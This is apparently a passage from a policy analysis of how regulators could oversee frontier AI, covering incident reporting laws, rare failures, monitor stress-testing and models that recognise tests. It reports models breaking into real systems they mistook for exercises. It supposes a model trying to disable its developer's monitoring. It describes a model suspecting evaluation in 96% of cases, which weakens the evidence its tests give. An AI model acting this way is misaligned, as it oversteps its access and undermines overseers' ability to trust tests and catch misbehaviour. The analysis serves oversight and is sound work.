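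If a report had been due, the public might not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53.

The EU's code of practice expects signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model, within five days. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this covers the break-ins. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test connected to the internet meets that description, though the Act's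 definition seems to be written for planned trials, and Anthropic did not plan this one.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Four months after the first disclosure, the authority with the strongest powers was still asking questions, much as Ofcom was in the first week of its dealings with X, though the Commission's powers were new and the law was unsettled. If the Commission does investigate, it will need the companies' configuration records and logs to learn how the tests went wrong, because evaluating the current models will only show what they can do.

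### Failures too rare to sample

Even a regulator with every power in the table would find safety claims about frontier models harder to test than the claims in the consumer cases. Reuters needed 55 requests to show that Grok still undressed people in images, because Grok complied most of the time. A severe failure in a well-guarded model may occur once in a million tasks or not at all.

Suppose a model tries to disable its developer's monitoring in one of every million tasks, and the company gives it 20 million tasks a year. The model will make about 20 attempts a year. A regulator who runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing even one, and by the rule of three would need to see none in three million tasks to put the rate below one in a million. Outside sampling doesn't work for behavior this rare, even with more testers.

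The regulator can instead look at whether the company would notice bad behaviour. A tester can stage as many incidents as they like, for example by having a model deliberately attempt to copy files it shouldn't touch, and count how often the company's monitoring raises an alarm. If the monitors catch all of 300 staged attempts, they probably miss fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind, and the company would be likely to catch all of the 20 real attempts a year. OpenAI and METR have already run an exercise to stress-test monitoring and plan another, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. However, real misbehaviour may look different from anything the testers think to stage.

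SB 53 ties its transparency report to deployment, meaning the release of a model to others, and external evaluators have often tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before the public can. Of the documents produced under the American laws, the summaries of internal risk that California collects come closest to covering this period, but the company writes them itself.

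### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios tend to be tidier and more dramatic than ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 paper, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that in a test by the institute, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

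A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would otherwise. But if the suspicion makes it more careful, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Suppose it passes all 1,000 tests but suspected a test in 960 of them. Only the other 40 results show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. If it had suspected nothing in any of the 1,000 tests, the limit would have been 0.3%.

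This calculation assumes that the 960 are no evidence of how the model behaves during ordinary work. If the model suspects tests just as often during ordinary work, they are evidence of that too. A regulator could check by comparing how often the model mentions that it might be in a test, in real conversations and in tests, but it would need the company's records of the model's reasoning.

The break-ins show that the opposite error is also dangerous, since the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise and behaved more recklessly as a result. Training models to assume they are always being tested might make them more careful in one setting but less careful in another.

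Testing from an ordinary account guards against a company giving testers special treatment, but it helps less when the model can detect a test from the request itself. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or replay real tasks from the company's logs with small changes. They can also look for internal signs that the model is treating a request as a test, and suppress them to see whether its behaviour changes, but these methods are still new and require access to the weights. Of the four authorities, only the Commission has a power that might cover such access, because Article 92 allows it to ask for "further appropriate technical means and tools" beyond an API.
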